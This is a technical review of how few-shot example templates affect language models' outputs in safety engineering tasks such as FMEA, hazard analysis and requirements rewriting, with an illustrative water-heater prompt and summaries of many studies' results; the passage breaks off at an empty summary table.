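High agreement between runs can be misleading too. Venkatesh, Oudmans and Zurfluh (2026), in *ACE*, used three small open models to turn FMEA tables into bowtie diagrams. A bowtie diagram has a critical event in the middle, causes on one side, consequences on the other, and barriers that prevent the event or limit its effects. They ran each combination of model, prompt and component ten times at a temperature of 0.5, with a different random seed each time, and all ten outputs were identical in every case.

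Some of these identical diagrams were wrong. One setup with the model Mistral left the barrier out of all ten diagrams for a sensor. For a bent shaft, Mistral invented barriers and Qwen-2.5 invented the critical event. Venkatesh and colleagues think the outputs were so stable because the prompts were strict, the tables were clean, and the models used a compressed format that leaves less room for variation. They warn that results may differ with uncompressed models or vaguer tasks. Some small models also failed to keep to the output format. In the first comparison of eight small models, 12 of 32 outputs were plain text instead of JSON.

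Sarkar's results show that choosing a model by its consistency can be misleading. Mistral's large model was slightly more consistent than its 8-billion-parameter model (0.80 against 0.77), but it found only 84% of the labelled items, while the smaller model found 94%.

Different models can also make the same mistake. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) gave five models readings from several safety sensors, at a temperature of zero. The models almost always noticed when one sensor exceeded its limit. But when several readings were high and each was just within its limit, all five models rarely or never gave a precautionary warning, in either of two prompt formats. Specialists had not yet confirmed that a warning was right in these combined cases, and the models, which included ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are now old. If the warnings were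 needed, though, taking a majority vote among the five models would not have corrected the mistake.

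## How a few-shot output template works

Engineers use few-shot output templates, which show the model examples of finished answers, to prevent format drift. The examples also affect the content, sometimes for the worse, because a model can copy a detail or a rating from them as readily as a field name.

### One template, part by part

A full template prompt has six parts. The task description specifies what to decide and which information to use. Field definitions specify what belongs in each field, and allowed values limit the fields that software will sort or count. Each completed example pairs a case with its answer. The new case follows in the same layout, and a reminder of the format comes last, just before the answer begins.

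In the following illustrative prompt, the question is about one possible unsafe control action of the water heater, and both examples are about a garage door.

```
TASK
Decide whether a control action can be unsafe in the way named as "Type".
Use only the system description.

FIELDS AND ALLOWED VALUES
Controller: the name used in the description
Control action: the name used in the description
Type: not provided / provided / wrong timing / wrong duration
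Result: unsafe / not applicable / cannot be determined
Context: the condition that makes the action dangerous, or "none"
Hazard: a hazard label from the description, or "none"
Missing fact: what someone must find out first, or "none"

EXAMPLE 1
System: A door controller sends a "close" command to a motor, which lowers
a garage door. H-1: the door presses on a person.
Check: close, provided
Answer:
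Controller: door controller
Control action: close
Type: provided
Result: unsafe
Context: a person is under the door
Hazard: H-1
Missing fact: none

EXAMPLE 2
System: the same garage door
Check: close, not provided
Answer:
Controller: door controller
Control action: close
Type: not provided
Result: not applicable
Context: none
Hazard: none
Missing fact: none

NEW CASE
System: A Controller sends an "enable" signal to a heater, which warms the
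water in a tank for as long as the signal lasts. A thermometer reports the
water temperature to the Controller. Water enters at 5 to 60 °C and flows
out at the same rate. H-1: the water flowing out is hotter than 90 °C.
Check: enable signal, wrong duration

FORMAT
Give the seven fields in the order shown and nothing else.
Answer:
```

Suppose an engineer gives the model only the heater's description and asks whether the signal could be dangerous if it lasts too long. A plausible answer, also invented, is "Yes. If the control unit leaves the heating on, the boiler may overheat and the pressure relief valve could open. Switch it off within 2 seconds of that. Risk: high."

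With the template, the same model might answer:

```
Controller: Controller
Control action: enable signal
Type: wrong duration
Result: unsafe
Context: the signal lasts more than 2 seconds after the relief valve opens
Hazard: H-1
Missing fact: none
```

| Error in the first answer | With the template |
|---|---|
| Prose instead of fields | Removed |
| "Control unit" for the Controller, "boiler" for the tank | Removed |
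| A risk rating that nobody requested | Removed |
| No hazard label | Removed |
| A relief valve that the heater does not have | Survives |
| A 2-second limit that nobody specified | Survives |
| No mention of the real danger, water that is already close to 90 °C | Survives |

The second answer is easier to import and to compare with other rows. It is also easier to approve by mistake, because the invented valve now appears in the correct field next to a valid hazard label.

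### Why the model continues the pattern

The examples do not change the model itself. They change the text from which the model computes a score for each possible next token, an effect known as in-context learning. Suppose the model is about to fill in the type, and treat each phrase as a single token for simplicity. Without the template, "applied too long" might score 3 and "wrong duration" 2, which at temperature 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the list of allowed values and the examples raise the score of "wrong duration" to 6, its probability becomes

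exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(3)) ≈ 95%

The unwanted phrase is now unlikely but still possible. Ruling it out takes constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

The examples can also raise the scores of "person" and "door", whether or not those words suit a water heater. The order of the fields matters too, because each completed field becomes part of the input for the next. In this template the model writes "unsafe" before it describes the context, so it may then produce a context that fits "unsafe".

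When a prompt contains both definitions and examples, a model can either apply the definitions or copy the examples. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes the two. Each prompt defined endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gave examples, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asked for the form for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

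Of 17 open models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the one that followed the definitions, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B copied, whereas the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

Yang and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training. After 336 to 630 billion tokens, the requested value began to influence the model's choice more than the closest example did, but the model beat chance on the task only after about 1.5 trillion tokens. A model can therefore respond to what is new in a case before it can work out the right answer. This is a good reason to check that the examples in a hazard template obey the field definitions exactly, since some models will follow the examples where the two disagree.

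### Wrong labels and recent labels

Early research suggested that it made little difference whether the answers in the examples were correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points.

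Other changes usually lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When the examples did not pair a text with a label, they helped little or not at all.

These models seem to have taken the layout, the possible answers and the kind of text from the examples, but to have relied on their training to choose an answer. If that holds for hazard analysis, including two correctly rated hazards in a prompt can show a model the format of a rating without teaching it how to choose the rating.

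Some effects were larger than the averages. Random labels lowered the score of one model, GPT-J, by nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases. Min and colleagues also cite a reply by Kim and colleagues (2022), who found that reversing the labels, rather than randomizing them, substantially lowered classification scores. None of the 26 sets required the model to write an open-ended answer, such as the context of an unsafe control action.

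Random labels did little harm on average, but the mix and order of the labels could matter a lot. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others as positive or negative. Accuracy ranged from 54% to 93% depending on the order of the examples. The model was biased towards predicting labels that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. With three positive examples followed by one negative, it classified nearly 90% of the reviews as negative.

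The bias also affected factual answers. When the prompt contained four solved questions, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four solutions, although repetition was correct in only 24.7% of cases.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. They put a meaningless input, such as "N/A", in place of the new case and measured which answer the prompt favoured. With one pair of examples, the model rated "N/A" positive with a probability of 61.8%. The correction divides the probability of each answer by its probability for the meaningless input. If a real review scores 58% positive and 42% negative, then

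positive: 0.58 / 0.618 ≈ 0.94

negative: 0.42 / 0.382 ≈ 1.10

and the corrected answer is negative. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

A project can use the same idea to quickly test a rating template by replacing the hazard with "N/A", running the prompt repeatedly and counting the ratings. If most runs return C3, that rating comes from the prompt or the model's training, because there is no hazard to rate.

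### What holds for newer models

Larger models learn more from the labels in the examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers flipped all the labels, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". Small models largely kept to the usual meanings, while larger ones could follow the flipped labels. Training models to follow instructions weakened this ability, according to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), but further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it.

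Small models still struggle with such labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed inverted labels on two sets of reviews in 51.6% and 52.6% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing. The paper also emphasises that no answer matched both the true label and the inverted one, which is guaranteed when the only two labels are opposites.

Recent large models can learn a relationship from examples alone. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra had to follow connections in a graph of fruit names without writing out its reasoning. Its accuracy exceeded 80% with 32 examples. A wrong rating in an example may therefore do more harm with a capable model than the 2022 results suggest, because it is better able to learn the mistake.

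Examples do not help every model. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, compared prompts with and without examples on 50 benchmarks. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, ran a similar comparison on logic questions, with eight correct examples. The table gives accuracy:

| Test | Model | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
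| 50 benchmarks | Qwen3.5-4B | 64.6% | 60.5% |
| 50 benchmarks | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.9% | 65.0% |
| 50 benchmarks | Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Hard logic questions | Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| Hard logic questions | Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Hard logic questions | Gemma-4-4B | 61.5% | 70.2% |
| Hard logic questions | Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% |

Size alone does not predict the effect, since examples helped the small Gemma model and slightly hurt the large one. The results for the 50 benchmarks are weak evidence of how a template with two examples would perform, because Mo and colleagues used as many examples as their limits on prompt length, memory and time allowed, in one case 512. They were also promoting an alternative to few-shot prompting.

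Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, used a standard prompt with a few solved examples to ask GPT-5.4 whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. The model answered "yes" in 304 of 308 cases, although only about half the clauses qualified. On the 154 cases kept for the final comparison, its accuracy was 53.9% with the examples and 92.9% with a prompt that gave only the rule, the clause and the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% and 97% with the same examples.

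Simpson and colleagues did not establish the cause. Their second prompt removed the examples but also changed the layout, and they tried it on only one task. They also sell a system that competes with direct use of language models. But a hazard template requires a similar judgment about whether a command is unsafe, and a model that nearly always answers "unsafe" would fill the reviewers' table with false alarms. Running the same known cases with and without the examples would reveal this problem before the project relies on the template.

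### Choosing the examples

More examples are not always better. In the tests by Min and colleagues, scores rose little beyond eight examples. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, asked five small models whether one sentence follows from another. A few representative examples often worked as well as a larger number. When the prompt had only one example, that example's label affected the results of most models. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, compared zero, one and three examples for the task of altering test inputs to find software faults. The choice of model and the complexity of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples alone.

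Missing answers can cause an apparent drop in accuracy. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), which tested calculations with dates and times, GPT-5-nano scored 0.766 with two examples and 0.658 with eight. The scoring counted missing answers as wrong, and the number of answers fell from 478 out of 500 to 412. If those counts apply to GPT-5-nano and its score is the share of all 500 questions it answered correctly, about 80% of the answers it gave were right in both conditions (383 of 478 and 329 of 412). A project that compares templates should therefore count missing answers separately from wrong ones.

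*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that as examples were added, their order mattered less in classification but more in reasoning tasks where the examples included written reasoning. *Order Matters* (2025) describes how to separate the effect of the examples' order from the effect of which examples are chosen. The tester first shuffles a fixed set of examples, then changes the set while keeping to one ordering rule. If shuffling changes many ratings on known cases, a project has reason to distrust the template, even if one order scores well.

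Using diverse examples can make results less sensitive to the order of the examples. *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning* (2025) tested all six orders of three examples. On two biomedical tasks, a method that chose diverse examples had the best typical score and the smallest spread in scores between orders, though the benefit depended on the task and on the software that retrieved the examples.

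Correct examples can mislead a model if they are all unusual in the same way. Qiu and colleagues inserted a negation into film reviews, so that "I can say" became "I can't say", and corrected the labels to match. When all 32 examples were of this kind, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. A car project that takes all its examples from icy roads at night runs a similar risk with a small model, even if experts agree with every rating.

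Software can retrieve solved cases that resemble the new one and use them as examples in place of fixed ones. *FMEA Builder* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2024) did this for the first part of an FMEA. Its best model found 8% of a machine's listed components without an example, 11% with a random one and 57% with retrieved ones. The random example showed the layout but supplied little relevant content. An example from a similar machine supplies many of the right component names, and perhaps some that the new machine lacks. Retrieved examples can also skew a rating, as they did in Iyenghar's tests.

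A negative case, such as the second garage-door example, shows the model that "unsafe" is not the only possible result. The best evidence on the mix of positive and negative cases comes from a model that marks other models' answers. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave Llama-3.1-8B four examples of accepted or rejected answers and asked it to judge 200 more. Human judges accepted 56.5% of the 200:

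| Examples in the prompt | Model accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

Too many positive examples made the model far too lenient, but too many negative ones did not make it too strict. Each imbalance appeared in only one set of examples, and the set with three positives also contained a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

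The balanced prompts were also inaccurate. The first produced 82 errors, compared with 73 for three positive examples, but its errors nearly cancelled out in the acceptance rate. A project that adjusts the mix of examples should therefore count false "unsafe" and false "not applicable" results separately.

The model's own answers can also act as examples. If an engineer works through a long table in one conversation, the earlier rows remain in the prompt and influence the later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found cases where errors and invented details carried over from earlier answers into later ones, even with GPT-5.2. Removing the earlier answers from the prompt prevented this in those cases. Starting each row with a fresh copy of the template should therefore limit the spread of errors, but the prompt then needs a list of component names to keep the rows consistent.

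### Copied details and skewed ratings

Copying is hardest to notice when the example and the new case are about the same subject. In *ESGLens*, Yang and Chen (2026) tried three prompt layouts for extracting facts from a company's environmental report. They rated the one with examples best because it produced a clean, structured summary. But when they asked about energy use, two of the ten extracted items were near-copies of the examples in the prompt. The model had changed only the page numbers, so the copied claims appeared to have a source in the report.

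Yang and Chen state that eight of the ten items were correct, but they also describe faults in two of those eight. One reported a plan as an achievement and the other gave a figure for water instead of energy, so by their account only six items were free of faults. This was one question about one report, so it shows that copying can happen, but not how often.

They recommend taking examples from a different subject, which is why the water heater template uses a garage door. "A person is under the door" would look absurd in a row about hot water, while a detail copied from another heater could go unnoticed. This advice conflicts with retrieval, which finds similar cases. A project that needs similar cases can give their components distinctive names, such as "valve EX-17", and have software search every answer for those names. This will catch a copied name but not a copied temperature or rating.

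Examples can also strengthen a model's existing bias. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o sorted students into two learning styles. With labelled examples, it correctly classified 112 of the 114 students in the larger group and none of the 39 in the smaller, yet its overall accuracy was 73%. If a template biased ratings towards QM in the same way, overall accuracy could again hide the errors.

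A model can also learn patterns from the examples that have nothing to do with the hazard. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studied how models learn to associate the length of a text with its label. If every unsafe case in a template has a long description and every harmless one a short description, a model may use length as a clue to the label. Using examples of similar length avoids this.

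### "Not applicable" and "cannot be determined"

A field can encourage invention simply because it is there. If a template has a field called "Response time" and both examples give a number, a number is the natural continuation even when the new description contains none. The field therefore needs a permitted way to say that there is no answer, and engineers need to know why there is none:

| Result | Meaning | Water heater example | Next step |
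|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The description shows that no listed hazard can follow | Withholding the signal leaves the heater off, and water at 60 °C or less stays below 90 °C | A reviewer checks the reasoning |
| Cannot be determined | The description lacks a fact that decides the answer | The signal stops 10 seconds late at 85 °C, and nobody has stated the heater's power or the tank's size | Someone finds the missing fact |

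In the second case, the answer depends on the missing fact. A 3 kW heater adds 30 kJ in 10 seconds. If we ignore the flow of water, that warms a 50-litre tank by about 0.1 °C but a 1-litre tank by about 7 °C, which takes the water from 85 °C to 92 °C. If the template used a single value such as "N/A" for both cases, a reader couldn't tell a finished check from an open question.

The closest measurements of how models use such values come from Moon's and Mohammadi's question-answering tests, in which models readily abstained or said what was missing when allowed to. A hazard template is harder because one answer can contain both known and unknown fields, and the model has to decide field by field.

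The illustrative template lists "cannot be determined" as an allowed result, but neither example uses it, and "Missing fact" is "none" in both. A model biased towards the answers in its examples will tend to write "none" again. A third example that omits a deciding fact from the description and names it in the answer would show the model how to use both fields.

To check whether the model uses "cannot be determined" properly, engineers can take 20 cases with known answers and prepare a second version of each with a deciding fact removed. The model should answer "cannot be determined" for nearly all the incomplete versions and almost none of the complete ones. If it gives that answer for 18 incomplete versions and 17 complete ones, it is using the phrase whether or not the deciding fact is present. Engineers can also check that the "Missing fact" field names the fact they removed.

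## What few-shot templates changed in tests

To measure what examples add to a prompt, a tester has to run it with and without them and keep everything else the same. Studies of safety analysis have rarely done this. SAFARI had no zero-shot condition, and the large gain Iyenghar reported came from retrieved cases that may have closely resembled the hazards under test.

Early work changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of templates. *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in which GPT-4 worked through a chain of prompts. The prompts for the first version came from published standards. Nine safety experts from three companies reviewed 20 hazardous events that this version generated for a function that steers a car around obstacles,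 and they made 71 comments. They objected to vague phrases such as "when necessary" and to safety goals that repeated one another.

The next version included generic worked examples, but also a carmaker's detailed internal process, an explanation with every answer, instructions for four kinds of safety goal and a search for duplicates. It analysed a different function, and four engineers judged it in demonstration sessions instead of filling in the earlier checklist. They found the safety goals properly structured, though some were irrelevant and others did not fully cover the hazardous event. Any of the changes could have improved the structure, and Nouri and colleagues credit the detailed process with a significant improvement.

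The HAZOP study by Fulford and colleagues, presented at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, has the same limitation, because its prompt combined the examples with several other techniques. One was "atom of thought", which breaks a problem into small self-contained questions. Expert review of the resulting HAZOP can show whether the combined prompt is useful, but not whether the examples contribute to that.

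### Rewriting 146 avionics requirements

In the most informative comparison, *Evaluating Template- and Model-Guided LLMs for Requirements Specification*, Darif, Benlagote and El Boussaidi (2026) asked three models to rewrite requirements from ARINC-653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, into a requirement template. The template allows any number of conditions but only one action. For example, one requirement in the human reference has two conditions: a call to the service that raises application errors and an error code for a missed deadline. Its one action is to set the return code to "invalid parameter".

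One dataset covers health monitoring, the service that detects and handles errors. It has 30 source requirements, which the human reference splits into 53. The other covers communication between processes, with 68 source requirements split into 93. For each source requirement, the model had to:

- split it into requirements with one action each
- choose a sentence pattern for every condition and action, from five types of condition and two types of action
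- fill the slots in each pattern, such as the subject, verb and object.

The zero-shot prompt already contained the full template, a definition of each pattern and a list of rules. The few-shot prompts added two to ten solved requirements. The comparison therefore shows what examples add to a written template, but not how much the template improves on a free-form request.

GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models, did best with eight examples:

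| Score | Health monitoring, no examples | Health monitoring, 8 examples | Communication, no examples | Communication, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, precision | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Splitting, recall | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Pattern choice | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Slot filling | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Overall correctness | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

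Precision is the share of the generated requirements that the model split correctly, and recall is the share of the expected requirements that it produced correctly split. Overall correctness gives splitting precision a weight of 0.2 and the other two steps 0.4 each. For communication with eight examples, that is

0.2 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.78 = 0.832

Without examples, the same sum gives 0.636. Slot filling contributes 0.136 of the 0.196 gain, pattern choice 0.056 and splitting only 0.004.

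Darif and colleagues expected examples to help mainly with splitting. In their discussion, they say pattern choice improved most clearly, citing a rise from 0.58 with retrieved text to 0.78 with examples. However, their results section lists those figures as slot-filling scores.

Overall correctness does not include recall, so leaving out a requirement does not directly lower a model's score. In health monitoring, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 0.64, which means it produced about 34 of the 53 expected requirements correctly split. It did no better with eight examples. About 19 were still missing or wrongly split, which could matter more to a safety engineer than the better wording of the rest.

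### Failures that drop out of the score

Darif and colleagues scored pattern choice only for correctly split requirements, and slot filling only within correctly chosen patterns. This shows which step causes errors, but a slot-filling score of 0.78 does not mean that 78% of all expected slots were right.

Multiplying recall, pattern choice and slot filling gives a rough estimate of that share, if requirements have similar numbers of patterns and slots. For communication with eight examples:

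0.83 × 0.89 × 0.78 ≈ 0.58

The table compares this estimate with the reported overall score for four of the GPT-5.4 prompts. The retrieved text consisted of eight short passages from the standard. The domain model is a structured list of the standard's concepts, permitted values and relationships.

| Prompt | Health monitoring, reported | Health monitoring, estimate | Communication, reported | Communication, estimate |
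|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 8 examples | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 8 examples and retrieved text | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whole domain model, no examples | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The benefit of examples remains strong for communication, where the estimate more than doubles. In health monitoring, the gain is modest, and the domain model without examples does slightly better than prompting with the eight examples.

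The estimate also casts doubt on one of the study's conclusions. Adding retrieved text to the examples lowered both reported scores, and Darif and colleagues suggest that the extra material confused the model. But in health monitoring, the retrieved text also raised splitting recall from 0.64 to 0.85. The later scores then included requirements that had previously failed at the splitting step and were probably harder, so they could fall even if the model handled the easier requirements as well as before. In communication, splitting recall stayed at 0.83, so the drop there is more likely to be real.

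For the small models, the overall score can rise while the complete result gets worse. With ten examples, Mistral's overall score for communication rose from 0.52 to 0.58, but its splitting recall fell from 0.57 to 0.19, and the estimate for the complete result fell from 0.11 to 0.08. The model did better on the few requirements it still split correctly.

### Eight examples or ten

These are the overall scores for every number of examples, with health monitoring before the slash and communication after it:

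| Examples | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.37 / 0.57 | 0.59 / 0.58 |

For GPT-5.4, two examples produced more than half of the gain on communication, and ten did slightly worse than eight on both datasets. Darif and colleagues call eight the optimal number, but the evidence is weak. They report 138 experiments, exactly the number of combinations of model, dataset and prompt setting in their results, so each combination seems to have run only once, at a temperature of 0.2.

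Some of the differences between scores look like noise. Mistral's score for communication falls from 0.60 to 0.46 and then rises to 0.55 as examples are added. In health monitoring, the difference in GPT-5.4's splitting recall between eight and ten examples is about three requirements. The benefit of examples for GPT-5.4 on communication is more certain than the best number of examples, since all five few-shot settings beat the zero-shot score by at least 0.11. A project could reasonably start with two to eight examples and repeat the test on its own requirements.

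### Matching the reference wording

The script that marked the answers ignored differences in capitalization, articles, verb tense and known variants such as "OS" and "operating system", but otherwise required subjects and objects to match the reference. If the reference had "detected error" and the model wrote "error", the script marked the slot wrong. GPT-5.4 also lost points for using the passive voice, which the prompt forbade. The zero-shot score for slot filling is therefore low partly because the script rejected some answers that had the right meaning but the wrong wording.

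This kind of marking gave the few-shot prompts an advantage. For each requirement, software picked the most similar solved requirements from the rest of the same dataset as examples. One of the researchers had written the reference versions, which a requirements expert and an industrial partner then checked. The examples therefore showed GPT-5.4 how that researcher names things, and copying the naming style raises the score whether or not the model understands the requirement any better. Consistent names are useful to a project, but the rise from 0.44 to 0.78 reflects both better wording and better content, and only an expert reading the answers could separate the two.

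The script also skipped optional details, which can include the timing. In an invented example that fits the template, the reference is "The OS shall stop the process before the restart", but a model writes "after the restart". The script would give the wrong requirement full marks because the subject, verb and object all match.

Roßkothen, Fuchß and colleagues (2026), in *On Converting Natural Language Requirements into Semi-Formal Templates Using LLMs*, compared automatic scores with the judgement of five requirements specialists at a car software supplier. BLEU, a standard measure of shared words and phrases, correlated only weakly with the specialists' ratings (0.27). The best single measure, which compares meanings, reached 0.45.

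The specialists rated 103 sets of rewritten requirements, some of them covering the same source requirement. Each set contained a human version, but the specialists did not know this. With a few-shot prompt and no automatic checks, the model Qwen3-235B did about as well as people:

| Rating | Qwen3-235B | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as it is | 49 | 53 |
| Needs a few seconds of correction | 21 | 18 |
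| Useful as a draft | 22 | 17 |
| No help | 11 | 15 |

Splitting requirements was a weak point here too. When the human reference split one requirement into two, the human versions averaged 1.65 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4, and Qwen3-235B's averaged 2.20. This comparison is based on only 20 ratings. The specialists also work for the company that helped develop the method, and the study had no zero-shot version, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the examples.

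### Component lists from similar machines

The gains are larger when the examples contain part of the answer. In *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment*, a later paper from the team behind *FMEA Builder*, Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025) gave models the name of a type of equipment, such as an electrical submersible pump, and asked which of its components can fail. Of their 714 expert FMEAs, they kept 72 for the final test and used 571 as a library from which software retrieved the FMEAs for the most similar equipment.

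The main score was an F1 score for the component lists, which counts two names as a match if their meanings are close enough. The ranges cover three ways of ordering the examples:

| Model | No examples | 5 retrieved examples | 15 retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.171 | 0.512–0.535 | 0.571–0.587 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.077 | 0.492–0.501 | 0.529–0.536 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.123 | 0.445–0.485 | 0.454–0.500 |

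Lynch and colleagues take the scores as evidence that both structure and content were good, because a badly structured list would match poorly. But a single score cannot show how much each improved. In the team's earlier test, retrieved examples helped a lot and a random example barely helped, so most of the gain probably came from the component names in the examples and the level of detail at which the experts list components.

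The lists remained far from complete. At its best, Llama 3 found 60.5% of the experts' components, and 56.9% of the components it listed matched theirs. An FMEA works out failure modes for each component on this list, so if a component is missing, all its failure modes are missing too. The models generally found more components with fifteen examples than with five, but Mixtral also listed more wrong ones. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the extra examples contained irrelevant material that the models failed to filter out.

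They also combined the answers of five set-ups that differed in model or in the order of the examples. When they kept only the components that all five set-ups had listed, 91% were correct, but the list included only 31% of the components the experts had listed. Keeping every component that any set-up had listed raised that share to 67%, but only 46% of the components kept were correct.

### Better structure with the same inventions

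In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) scored format and content separately and found that examples improved structure and clarity but did not reduce invented requirements. They used five kinds of prompt to ask five small open models to turn 90 app reviews into a requirements specification with set sections. The constraint-based prompt gave explicit rules, such as the required structure and an instruction to make each requirement unique. The role-based prompt told the model to act as a professional.

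One researcher rated the results from 1 to 5. Fidelity measures how well a specification avoids requirements that have no basis in the reviews. Averaged over the five models, the ratings were:

| Prompt | Structure | Completeness | Fidelity | Conciseness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Few-shot | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
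| Constraint-based | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Role-based | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

Few-shot prompting raised the structure rating by one point for Mistral, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 Mini, and left it unchanged for Llama 2 and Llama 3. It did not change any model's fidelity rating. The explicit rules did not change any model's structure rating, which suggests that small models can follow a layout more easily when the prompt shows it filled in.

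The evidence is limited because a single rater gave the scores and nobody checked them, whole-number ratings hide small changes, and the models are old. The tests also used app reviews, which differ from safety documents. Dąbrowski and colleagues tested two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, but on linking project documents and without few-shot prompts.

Examples helped more when the models only had to choose a label. When the models sorted reviews into feature requests, bug reports and other comments, examples raised the average macro-F1 from 0.59 to 0.68. More than half of the gain came from Llama 2, which improved from 0.32 to 0.57, while Gemma 2 did not improve. When the models sorted reviews by the quality they mention, such as usability or performance, examples raised the average only from 0.47 to 0.49.

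### A formal sentence without its deadline

Stricter sentence patterns make it easier to check the format, but meaning can get lost in the conversion. Shrestha, Schlingloff and Großmann (2026), in *LESS Guidance*, a talk at an ETSI workshop, used examples to teach models the Language for Embedded Safety and Security (LESS). LESS has a formal grammar, so software can check whether a sentence is valid. The tests covered two systems:

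| | Heart-assist device | Engine controller |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements to convert | 28 | 25 |
| Examples in the prompt | 7 | 5 |
| Models | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-V3.1 |

For the engine controller, most of the generated requirements matched the reference exactly. The larger models followed the grammar even without examples and rarely hallucinated, so the choice of examples mattered most for the small models. The two systems used different models, so a difference between their results could come from the system or the model. *LESS is More* (Shrestha et al., 2026) reports that structured prompts made the requirements significantly more accurate and consistent. Structured prompts also include the grammar rules, so the improvement can't be credited to the examples alone.

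In the abstract of the talk, Shrestha and colleagues warn that a conversion can be grammatically correct and still have the wrong meaning. One conversion on their slides has this problem. The original requirement for the heart-assist device says that the user "should immediately receive a message" if a combination of pumps and tubes is not recommended. The LESS version says that the user "SHALL receive A message". It drops "immediately" and replaces "should", which usually marks a recommendation in safety standards, with the mandatory "shall".

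A grammar check would accept the new sentence. Using this pair as an example in a prompt could lead a model to drop deadlines from other requirements too.

Shrestha and colleagues also had the models write test cases, once from the original requirements and once from the LESS versions. The tests written from the original wording had more hallucinations and wrong details, while those written from LESS had a high success rate. This result is a good reason to use a formal sentence as an intermediate step, provided someone has compared it with the original. For example, a test written from the LESS sentence about the message would check that the message arrives, but not how soon.

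### Measured effects

In this table, "not isolated" means that the study changed other things along with the examples.

| Study | Comparison | Effect on format | Effect on content | Zero-shot control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
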